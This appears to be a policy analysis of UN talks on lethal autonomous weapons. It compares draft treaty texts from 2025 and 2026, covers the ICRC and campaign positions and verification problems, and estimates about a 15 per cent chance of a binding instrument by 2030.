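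The text prohibits only systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, as Human Rights Watch notes. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS defines these as weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature, or otherwise have no lawful use. Existing law bars states from using such weapons, so a treaty whose prohibitions stopped there would add nothing new in its first tier.

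The text also requires "control and human judgement" and lists measures for exercising them. Pakistan offered the group a useful distinction in 2025, Hankyoreh 21 reports. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on that decision by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. With the tank-hunting drone, the commander exercises judgement before launch, about an area and a type of vehicle, and can exercise control afterwards only if the recall works. Turkey stated for the record that the words do not require constant direct control in every phase of use, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

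The wording on legal review became stronger. The December draft said that states "should" examine whether a new weapon would break the law, and by the last day "should" had become "must". Turkey reads this as limited to each state's existing obligations, in which case it adds nothing for a state with no treaty duty to review its weapons.

The accountability paragraphs rest on the old principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The December draft also required states to keep people individually accountable through a chain of command and to have effective internal means of investigating incidents. On 3 September the chair shortened one of the closing paragraphs, apparently the one on investigations, to what he called the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

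### What the late changes do

The table sets the December 2025 draft beside the adopted text, as Hankyoreh 21 and the chair described it.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | No separate rule |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons with no lawful use | States "shall refrain" | No rule |
| Number of attacks a weapon may make on its own | States should limit it | No limit |
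| Significant changes a weapon makes to its own mission | Only with human intervention | No rule |
| Later modifications to a weapon | States should review them | No rule |
| Capabilities and effects of a weapon | States should ensure that users understand them | Users must be able to understand its use and effects |

The rule on a weapon changing its own mission seems to have been dropped in the final hours, since Turkey was still commenting on it on Friday afternoon. The small wording change in the last row moves the duty from the soldier to the weapon's design. A soldier who launches a drone without understanding it could satisfy the new wording, provided that a soldier could have understood it.

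The first row shows the most serious loss. Under the December wording, an army that could not foresee whom its rifle-hunting drone would attack would break the rule by launching it. Without that wording, a critic has to argue from the general ban on indiscriminate attacks. Israel objected that the law requires only a reasonable assessment of expected harm, based on the information available before an attack, and does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of using it. The United States objected that the clause duplicated another one, which allows use only in accordance with international law. The two objections conflict, since the clause could not both add to existing law and merely repeat it. Austria saw no problem with the clause, since it had been in the draft for a long time without dispute.

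The December 2025 draft contains none of the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability", although Brazil recalled that three of them had always been there. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked for the concepts to be restored, and the chair's June version included them. In September, Russia, India and Israel complained that some of the terms were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then defined them, describing traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey called absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. The terms were dropped anyway. Without traceability in the text, investigators of a wrongful strike may find that the army kept no record of what the weapon did.

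The third change only reorders words. The June draft required "human judgement and control", and the final text requires "control and human judgement". Portugal, Pakistan and others feared that "control", no longer modified by "human", could mean control by the machine. That reading is strained because a person must still exercise judgement, but a government that wants software to supervise software can argue for it more easily than under the June draft.

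### The Red Cross and the campaign

The ICRC considered the July draft, before these cuts, good enough to start negotiations but not to finish them, and it wanted two additions. The first would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, as earlier drafts had. The second would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or that use a target profile representing people. The quoted phrase comes almost unchanged from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The second addition would cover a sentry gun that fires at whoever crosses a line, as well as the rifle-hunting drone.

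The ICRC's reasons go beyond the battlefield. It expects police forces to want such weapons once they exist, although human rights law allows deadly force only as a last resort, and it expects armed groups and criminals to obtain them. The ICRC has kept raising the subject since the Review Conference, and its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog on 3 December, calls on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. The UN Secretary-General supports the same two bans, on anti-personnel systems and on unpredictable weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

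Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it, and asks for a binding instrument with clear rules to secure that control. The ICRC agrees on the principle of human control, but told the Secretary-General that the principle could guide the drafting even if the treaty did not list human control as a requirement.

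The ICRC would allow the tank-hunting drone, within limits, if its effects are predictable. The campaign doubts that people could meaningfully control many of the more complex systems, so a drone with opaque software might fail its test even if it attacked only tanks. The ICRC's bans are easier to apply, because a lawyer can ask what a weapon aims at, but it is not necessarily easier to get states to accept them. The British campaign group Article 36 (2025) listed two big gaps in the draft early that year: it did not clearly require users to understand a system, and it did not deal strongly with anti-personnel weapons. By September 2026 the chair had partly filled the first gap, but the July draft still contained no ban on targeting people.

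### Verification

The December draft provides for no inspections. Its only measure for checking compliance is a voluntary exchange of practices on legal review, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrecy. The final session made no progress toward outside checks, and Turkey put on record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

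Even a willing government would struggle to prove that it complied. Engineers can change a drone's software in minutes, after the inspectors have left. Access to the code might not help much, because a trained neural network contains no readable list of what it will attack. Inspectors would have to test it, and Stop Killer Robots warns that realistic simulations give a fair indication only for simpler systems that behave the same way each time. The network problem that EJIL: Talk! raises makes inspection harder still, because inspectors can't tell in advance which equipment makes up the weapon if the sensor that finds a target and the launcher that hits it change from one attack to the next.

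The September description adds a further difficulty because it depends on what a weapon can do. It covers a piloted drone with a dormant autonomous mode even if no soldier ever switches the mode on. The drone's owner could truthfully report that people had chosen every target so far, but an inspector would still have to find the mode.

A duty to keep logs would have come closest to a remedy, and the traceability wording could have led to such a duty. Logs let investigators establish after a strike whether a person or the software selected the target, but the army would hold them and could decide what to release. Members of the mine ban treaty report their stocks each year and can ask for a fact-finding mission, which works tolerably well because inspectors can count mines. For autonomous weapons, negotiators could realistically hope for annual reports on national rules and reviews, and a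 duty on each state to investigate its own incidents.

### Five legal forms

Most supporters of a binding instrument have asked for a sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocol could use the convention's meetings and support staff, though each party would still decide whether to join. Like the convention, it would apply only to armed conflict, so it would not cover the police use that worries the ICRC. SIPRI lists the convention's focus on humanitarian law among the main complaints about the Geneva talks, since that focus leaves little room for human rights or the danger of escalation.

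A free-standing treaty could cover all of these. Its negotiators would have to set up everything else from scratch, including the meetings and the budget, and persuade governments to join one more treaty.

A framework treaty would contain a few general duties and leave the details to later protocols. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on chemicals, and states added them in a 1987 protocol. Governments can agree on a short text quickly, which would help them meet a 2030 deadline, but they may never write the protocols.

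An instrument with binding and non-binding parts would suit the experts' drafts. The ICRC (2021) wrote that common policy standards and good-practice guidance could complement new legal rules. But objectors might move every contested rule into the non-binding part.

The United States prefers a political declaration. SIPRI also mentions a manual on how existing law applies. The UN's disarmament research institute presented something close to one in Geneva in March 2026, which UNODA describes as a field manual with catalogues of realistic scenarios and questions to guide a state's legal analysis. Like a declaration, a manual would create no obligations.

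| Form | Likely route | Who would probably join | Counts as a yes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Consensus | Most parties, perhaps some of the major powers | Yes |
| Free-standing treaty | Majority | Willing states | Yes |
| Framework treaty | Either | More states than for a detailed treaty | If it contains a duty on autonomous weapons |
| Binding and non-binding parts | Mainly consensus | Many CCW parties, France among them | If states join it as a treaty and one such duty is binding |
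| Political declaration | Consensus, or any group of states | Possibly the United States | No |

### The declarations that already exist

States have been writing non-binding texts on military AI since 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed the Political Declaration that the United States launched that year. It recommends legal reviews, testing, training, steps against bias and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The experts' drafts also recommend most of these measures, which helps explain why Washington could accept them.

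The other series is the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. The summits are more open than the Geneva talks because companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside governments, but as SIPRI points out, they have no authority to make law.

A political declaration may not always be available as a fallback. The United States and China both endorsed the summits' call to action in 2023, but China did not endorse the Seoul document the following year. At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. If the expert group ends up writing a political declaration, it will need the consent of both governments, which recently refused to endorse a milder one.

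### Strict rules or many members

The September negotiations suggest what kind of protocol the United States and Russia would accept. The United States objected to the clause on unforeseeable effects, arguing that another clause already covered the point, and Israel argued that the law did not require it. A rule that satisfies both countries can neither add to the law nor settle what it means. To get one disputed paragraph through, the chair replaced its wording with language from the convention's preamble, because every party had already agreed to that. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control. The mandate for 2027 and 2028 starts from the requirements of existing humanitarian law, and a protocol written under it by consensus would probably only restate those requirements for autonomous weapons.

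Such a protocol would still have some value because the United States, Turkey, Israel and India have not joined the 1977 treaty that obliges states to review new weapons. By joining a protocol that contained this duty without Turkey's qualification, they would accept it in a treaty for the first time. Turkey insisted on the qualification in September, presumably to avoid taking on that new obligation.

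Willing states negotiating alone could go further because the governments that struck out the clauses in September would not have a vote. They could start from the July draft, restore the limit to military objectives by nature, and add the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. But fewer states would join, because armies that are short of soldiers want machines that can hold ground against infantry, and the ban would prohibit them.

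The coalition would face the same trade-off. France told the expert group in September that it could accept a weaker text than most supporters wanted. If the willing states need France and Germany, they may have to weaken or drop the ban on targeting people, which would leave their text closer to the July draft than to the ICRC's proposal. A dozen committed governments could keep the ban, but their treaty would have much less influence.

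Supporters also disagree about whether a weak protocol is better than none. Blanchard found that some policymakers think modest rules are likely to prevent stronger ones later, while others see even a non-binding text as a step towards law. The governments that refused a weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011 already had a strict treaty to protect. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no such treaty, and in November 2026 they accepted a weak mandate to avoid leaving with nothing. They would probably accept a weak protocol for the same reason.

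## How likely is an instrument by 2030?

The chance that states adopt a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2030 is about 15 per cent. Most of that comes from the possibility that willing governments write their own treaty, and the Geneva talks contribute two or three percentage points. These probabilities are judgements informed by the record of earlier talks, but nobody can measure how ready Ireland or Brazil will be to break with the CCW in 2028.

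### Published forecasts

Few people have published a number, and none of them was answering quite this question.

| Event | Date of figure | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States signs a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" before 2031 | December 2024 | 11% | 46 |
| The same | October 2025 | 5% | 48 |
| States with at least half the world's population sign a new treaty on autonomous weapons by 23 March 2025 | February 2025 | 29% | 9 |

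The first two figures come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. The user crule posted *Will the United States sign a Treaty* in November 2021. The headline number is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. In December 2024 the mean was 15.7 per cent, well above the median, so a minority of forecasters must have thought an American signature much more likely than the rest did.

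The figure on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021) fell from 11 per cent in December 2024 to 5 per cent in October 2025, when it had moved two points within a week. The shorter time left explains little of the fall, because the figure would still have been about 9.5 per cent if the chance per year had stayed the same. The return of President Trump in January 2025 is a more likely cause. Even the lower figure is old, since it predates the first American vote against the General Assembly's resolution and all of the Review Conference.

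A treaty could be adopted without the United States signing it, so the chance of a treaty must be higher than the chance of an American signature. How much higher depends on how often the United States signs. It has accepted three of the six treaties that past weapons campaigns won, counting its signature of the Arms Trade Treaty, but only one of the four that states finished outside the CCW. If it signed half of such treaties, a 5 per cent chance of an American signature would imply a 10 per cent chance of a treaty, and if it signed a quarter, the implied chance would be 20 per cent.

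That range is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from dividing one small, uncertain number by another. The United States would very probably refuse a treaty written without it in the next four years, and in that case 5 per cent is too high. Forecasters also gain little by lowering an answer from 5 to 1 per cent on a question that stays open until 2031.

The wording causes two more problems. A treaty that banned some autonomous weapons and restricted the rest might not count as a treaty on their "prohibition". And a state joins a CCW protocol by notifying its consent, without signing anything. On a strict reading, the question could therefore resolve as no even if the United States accepted a protocol.

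The third figure comes from *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23*, a market on Manifold, a site where users bet play money. The price was 29 per cent with weeks to go, which was plainly too high, because governments had not even opened treaty negotiations. One commenter pointed out that China and India have about 1.4 billion people each. Without those two, states with 77 per cent of the rest of the world's population would have had to sign to meet the market's terms. No such treaty appeared. The market had only nine traders and 133 units of play money, so nobody stood to gain much by correcting the price, and it is no use for forecasting 2030.

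Definitions matter as much in related forecasting questions. On a Metaculus question opened in May 2025, 17 forecasters gave a median date of May 2031 for a G-20 army to field lethal weapons with no human in the loop. By 2025, Ukraine was already reporting that Russia, a G-20 member, had a drone that selects its own targets. The forecasters either doubted such reports or defined autonomy much more strictly than the diplomats in Geneva.

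The site also has a forecast for whether "slaughterbots" will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. It rose from 68 to 80 per cent over the same period that the forecast for an American signature fell from 11 to 5 per cent. The two groups of forecasters may not overlap, but together the forecasts suggest that people on the site expect the weapons to do harm and doubt that this will bring the United States into a treaty.

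Optimists have tended to describe the odds in words rather than numbers. After two days of talks at the UN, evidently the New York consultations of May 2025, the journalist Goldberg wrote in *The UN has a rare shot at reducing the risks of AI* that a binding treaty was "very much within reach". His judgement deserves some respect because he has covered the UN for nearly 20 years, but he gave neither a probability nor a date, and a treaty can be within reach and still unlikely. Over the next eighteen months, the parties refused to open negotiations.

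### The consensus route

The parties would have to complete three steps to have a CCW protocol by the end of 2030.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The expert group agrees on a text by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| No party then insists that the text stay non-binding | 7% |
| The parties adopt it by the end of 2030 | 60% |
| All three | 2.5% |

Despite the group's poor reputation, its record supports the 60 per cent estimate for an agreed text. It agreed on something of substance in 2019, 2023 and 2026, and failed outright only in 2021. It reaches agreement by deleting whatever any participant refuses to accept. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, the presiding official thanked Robert in den Bosch for three years of leadership that had ended in consensus.

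The next text will be harder to agree on than the last one. The group has fewer days than it had for the list of elements, and it must also recommend a legal form. Governments that could accept a list because it committed them to nothing will read an instrument more carefully. These are reasons to put the probability below the three in four that the group's record suggests.

The second step is where the route nearly closes. At the 2028 meeting the outgoing American administration will still instruct the delegation, so a binding text has almost no chance before 2029. After that, three things have to happen:

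- The United States stops objecting. If a Democrat has an even chance of winning in November 2028, would let a modest protocol pass two times in five, and a Republican would do so one time in ten, the chance is 25 per cent.
- Russia lets the text pass as well. It has always held out against binding rules, but it has seldom had to do so alone in the final hours. With the Americans gone, the chance is perhaps 30 per cent.
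- Turkey, Israel, India and the rest go along. Most of them would follow the larger powers, so 90 per cent seems fair.

Multiplying the three estimates gives just under 7 per cent. The Russian estimate is the weakest because nobody outside Moscow can say what would make Russia give way, whereas the American one is based on a pattern of elections and policy reviews that has happened before.

The November mandate's mention of a "binding protocol" as a possible result doesn't justify a higher estimate. Under the 2021 mandate, quoted in CCW (2022), the group already had to take into account "the example of existing protocols". It then met for five years without recommending a protocol.

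If the objectors gave way, the parties would have a 60 per cent chance of adopting a protocol in time, an estimate that allows for considerable delay. Protocol V took eleven months from mandate to adoption, and a decision in November 2029 would leave twelve. But a new American government needs time to review its policy, and a decision in principle might not come until November 2030. The parties' annual meetings are also short, three days in 2027, which is enough to approve a finished protocol but hardly enough to write one.

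### The majority route

A launch of talks here means a General Assembly vote to convene a negotiating conference, an Article 8 conference, or a government's invitation to negotiate a treaty by a stated date. Willing states can launch talks before the CCW parties meet in late 2028 or wait for the result.

An early launch has about a 5 per cent chance. No government announced talks in the two weeks after the Review Conference, and the expert group's mandate gives cautious foreign ministries an excuse to wait until 2028. Pakistan told the conference that its decision on a mandate "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention", according to Løvold. Four days later, Pakistan and every other party allowed the weaker mandate to pass. A shock, such as a massacre that investigators could trace to software, might still produce an early launch, as might a March 2027 session that stalls over its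 agenda.

Public opinion adds little to the likelihood of an instrument by 2030. Løvold reports that 94 per cent of Britons surveyed for the Future of Life Institute wanted a treaty to control AI weapons, with similar support in France and Germany. However, a campaign group paid for the poll, and "control" is easy to support. Britain still resisted binding rules a month later, which suggests that few voters choose a government on this issue.

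If the 2028 meeting ends without the experts agreeing on a text, the chance that a government launches its own talks by June 2029 is about 30 per cent. Talks launched after that date would not finish by the end of 2030 if they moved at the pace of the cluster munitions talks. Review Conferences have rejected widely supported demands for stronger rules at least five times: on anti-personnel mines in 1996, on cluster munitions and anti-vehicle mines in 2006, and on autonomous weapons in 2021 and 2026. A government launched its own talks within months of two of those refusals. That rate of two in five is too high for 2028, because many of the European governments that would have to take part depend on the United States for their defence and are rearming.

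If the experts have agreed on a text, the chance of a launch falls to about 10 per cent. A government that has just welcomed a declaration in Geneva will find it awkward to say the declaration isn't good enough, though a few might do so.

AMC Insights (2026), a series published at Uppsala University, recommends modelling negotiations on the Oslo talks on cluster munitions, but a government would have to act on this advice.

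Talks usually succeed once they begin. Since 1990, all four sets of talks in which a majority could ultimately prevail have succeeded. If states launched talks before the 2028 meeting, they would therefore have about an 80 per cent chance of finishing them.

A launch between late 2028 and June 2029 would leave 18 to 25 months, and three of the four precedents were fast enough to finish in that time. The chance of success after such a launch is only 50 per cent, because supporters have not settled whether to ban weapons that target people, and because they might accept a consensus rule to keep France or Germany in the negotiations. However, low turnout would not prevent a yes, because a treaty among fifteen states counts if any state may join it.

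### Putting the routes together

The routes depend on each other, so tracing each sequence of events is safer than estimating a separate probability for each route and combining the two.

| Sequence | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Willing states launch talks before the 2028 meeting and finish | 0.05 × 0.8 | 4.0% |
| The experts agree on a text, and the parties adopt it as a protocol | 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.07 × 0.6 | 2.4% |
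| The experts agree on a text, but willing states launch talks anyway and finish | 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 2.9% |
| The experts agree on no text, and willing states launch talks and finish | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 5.7% |
| **Any of these** | | **15%** |

The 0.95 is the chance that nobody launches early. The calculation leaves out a few unlikely sequences, such as a vote in the General Assembly in late 2029 followed by a treaty within the year, which might add half a percentage point.

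On these estimates, a treaty by 2030 is slightly less likely if the experts in Geneva agree on a text than if they fail. If they agree and nobody has launched talks by then, the chance is about 9 per cent, with 4 points from a possible protocol and 5 from a breakaway. If they fail and nobody has launched talks, it is 15 per cent, all from a breakaway. The result depends on the judgement that an agreed text would discourage willing states from breaking away. If the chance of their starting a breakaway after an agreed text were 22 per cent instead of 10, a treaty would be equally likely either way.

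Failure in 2028 would also leave little time before the 2030 deadline. Had the talks broken down in November 2026 instead, with the same 30 per cent chance of a launch, the willing states would have had four years and an 80 per cent chance of finishing, or 24 per cent overall. Two more years of talks in Geneva reduce that to 15 per cent. Russia and the United States did not need to kill the treaty in November, because delay alone substantially lowers the chance of finishing it by 2030.

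### What moves the result most

The next table changes one group of inputs at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Low value | High value | Chance of a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing states launch talks: early / after an agreed text / after no text | 2% / 4% / 15% | 12% / 20% / 50% | 8% to 26% |
| They finish in time: early launch / late launch | 60% / 30% | 90% / 75% | 11% to 20% |
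| All parties accept a binding text | 2% | 20% | 13% to 19% |
| The experts agree on a text | 40% | 80% | 16% to 14% |
| The parties adopt a binding text in time | 40% | 80% | 14% to 16% |

The estimate depends most on whether a government is willing to launch a treaty process without the major powers and whether others would follow, which is why the three chances in the first row are grouped together. The probability would be nearer 25 per cent if Norway or Austria has only been waiting for the Geneva talks to fail, and nearer 8 per cent if the war in Ukraine has ended the era of treaties made without the major powers.

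The chance is 4 per cent if the first three rows and the last all take their low values, and 40 per cent if they all take their high values. Neither case is likely, since it requires every judgement to be wrong in the same direction, so the range of 8 to 26 per cent is a better guide to the uncertainty.

Raising the chance that the objectors accept binding law to 20 per cent, three times the central value, would add only about four percentage points to the overall probability. To justify 20 per cent, one would have to believe that Russia will probably give way once the United States does, or that the next American president will drop the objection whoever wins.

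### Compared with past campaigns

The record of past campaigns gave a range of 14 to 20 per cent, with reasons to prefer the lower end, and a rule of thumb based on the campaign's age gave an upper bound of 23 per cent. An estimate of 15 per cent is consistent with both. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chances of launching and finishing talks are estimated from the same few treaties.

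The campaign has more governments on its side than the mine or cluster munitions campaigns had at their first conferences, 98 by Stop Killer Robots' count compared with 75 and 46. But those 75 and 46 had come to a meeting outside the CCW, while the 98 were asking for a negotiation inside it. This difference seems more important than the larger number of supporters, and it is the main reason not to put the probability above 20 per cent.

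### Other outcomes

| Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| States adopt a binding instrument | End of 2030 | 15% |
| States adopt a binding instrument | End of 2029 | 6% |
| A binding instrument enters into force | End of 2030 | 1% |
| The United States, Russia or China consents to be bound | End of 2030 | Below 0.5% |
| States complete a new non-binding instrument | End of 2030 | 50% |

The probability of an instrument by the end of 2029 is less than half the main estimate because so much has to wait for the 2028 meeting. Talks launched early would still add nearly three percentage points. Talks launched after the meeting would add about the same, but they would have to move as fast as those on mines or nuclear weapons. A protocol by the end of 2029 would require a new president to reverse US policy within ten months of taking office, so that route adds less than one point.

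Of the six earlier treaties, the mine ban entered into force fastest, 17 months after adoption, while the treaty on nuclear weapons took 42 months. At the mine ban's pace, a text would have to be adopted by July 2029 to enter into force by the end of 2030. The chance of that is about 3 per cent, and even then the ratifications might not arrive in time. Willing states could speed up entry into force by setting a threshold lower than the 30 ratifications that the cluster munitions treaty required. But states are slow to join even a treaty that requires them to give up nothing. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, more than thirty years after its adoption, according to 日本時事新聞.

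For one of the three powers to be bound by 2030, a treaty would have to be adopted early enough for that power's government to complete its domestic procedures. Only China has a realistic chance of being bound by then. It might favor a narrow protocol, but one would most likely be adopted in November 2030, weeks before the deadline. A treaty made by willing states could come sooner, but all three powers would almost certainly stay out of it.

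A non-binding instrument here means a finished political declaration, manual or similar text specifically on autonomous weapons, agreed after November 2026 by the CCW parties or by a group of states that others can join. This excludes the list of elements, a non-binding text that the Review Conference has already endorsed. If the experts agree on a text by 2028, there is about a 65 per cent chance that the parties adopt it in non-binding form within two years. The other 35 per cent allows for a deadlock over legal form, in which supporters of a treaty refuse to accept a text labelled voluntary. If the experts do not agree by 2028, the chance of a non-binding instrument by 2030 is perhaps 30 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance that the experts agree by 2028, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 51 per cent.

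Governments could also issue a declaration outside the CCW, which raises the figure slightly. The United States and China refused to endorse the military AI declaration of February 2026, which lowers it. A non-binding text does not rule out a treaty, since different groups of states could adopt the two in the same year.

### Signposts, with dates

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of news should move a forecast. A forecast of 15 per cent, expressed as odds, is 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.176. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the news if a treaty is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no treaty is coming. News that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of one and does not change the forecast, even if it is widely reported.

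In the autumn of 2027, the sponsors might write "legally binding" into the First Committee's draft after four years of avoiding the subject, and the committee might pass it. If states are going to adopt a treaty by 2030, the chance of such a vote might be 30 per cent, and no higher because most of the sequences that lead to a treaty begin after the 2028 meeting. If no treaty is coming, the chance might be 10 per cent, since sponsors have kept the legal form out of the draft to protect their majority. The vote would therefore be three times as likely if a treaty is coming, which would raise the odds to 0.529 and the forecast from 15 to 35 per cent.

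If the committee repeats its 2026 wording, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.9, and the forecast falls to 12 per cent. This fall is much smaller than the rise after a strong draft, because repeated wording is the expected outcome.

Another 160 votes for the old wording would by themselves be nearly useless as evidence that a treaty is coming, because the committee would almost certainly pass that wording either way.

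A blocked agenda at the March 2027 session would get more attention than it deserves. It would damage the consensus route, which already had little chance of producing a treaty, and make a breakaway process somewhat more likely. If the chance of a blocked agenda is 25 per cent in the cases that lead to a treaty and 20 per cent in the others, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 and the forecast rises from 15 to 18 per cent.

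The table applies the same reasoning to the other dates. The figures from November 2028 onwards come directly from the sequences above and apply only if nobody has launched talks earlier.

| Date | What to look for | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 March 2027 | Russia or another party blocks the expert group's agenda | 18% |
| 30 August–3 September 2027 | A draft with new duties, worded as "shall", survives the session | About 19% |
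| Around the start of November 2027 | The First Committee's draft calls for a legally binding instrument | 35% if it does, 12% if not |
| 10–12 November 2027 | The parties add meeting days for 2028 | 15–16% |
| Around the start of November 2028 | The First Committee votes to convene a negotiating conference | About 65% |
| November 2028, parties' annual meeting | Agreed text, legal form still open | 9% |
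| The same meeting | Agreed text, explicitly non-binding | 5% |
| The same meeting | No agreed text | 15% |
| By June 2029 | A government invites others to finish a treaty by a stated date | 50% |
| July 2029 | No government has done so | 3% |

The August 2027 figure is based on the assumption that the chance of a binding text would rise from 7 to 20 per cent if the word "shall" stayed in the draft. That would be the first evidence that the objectors might accept binding law, but the word would still have to get through two more sessions.

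The forecast is 65 per cent if the Assembly votes in 2028 to convene a conference. This is below the 80 per cent for early launches in general because delegates would have only 2029 and 2030 to negotiate. If the resolution required the conference to decide by consensus, as the 2009 resolution on the arms trade did, a single objector could again block the text on the last day. The forecast should then be closer to 40 per cent, unless the sponsors had also arranged to bring the text back to the Assembly.

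The American election of 7 November 2028 falls close to the parties' meeting, and commentators will probably overrate its effect. Even a Democratic victory would raise the chance of a protocol only from about 2.5 per cent to 4 per cent, since Russia would still have to agree. The more important development to watch that winter is whether a foreign minister returns from Geneva and arranges a conference to negotiate a treaty.
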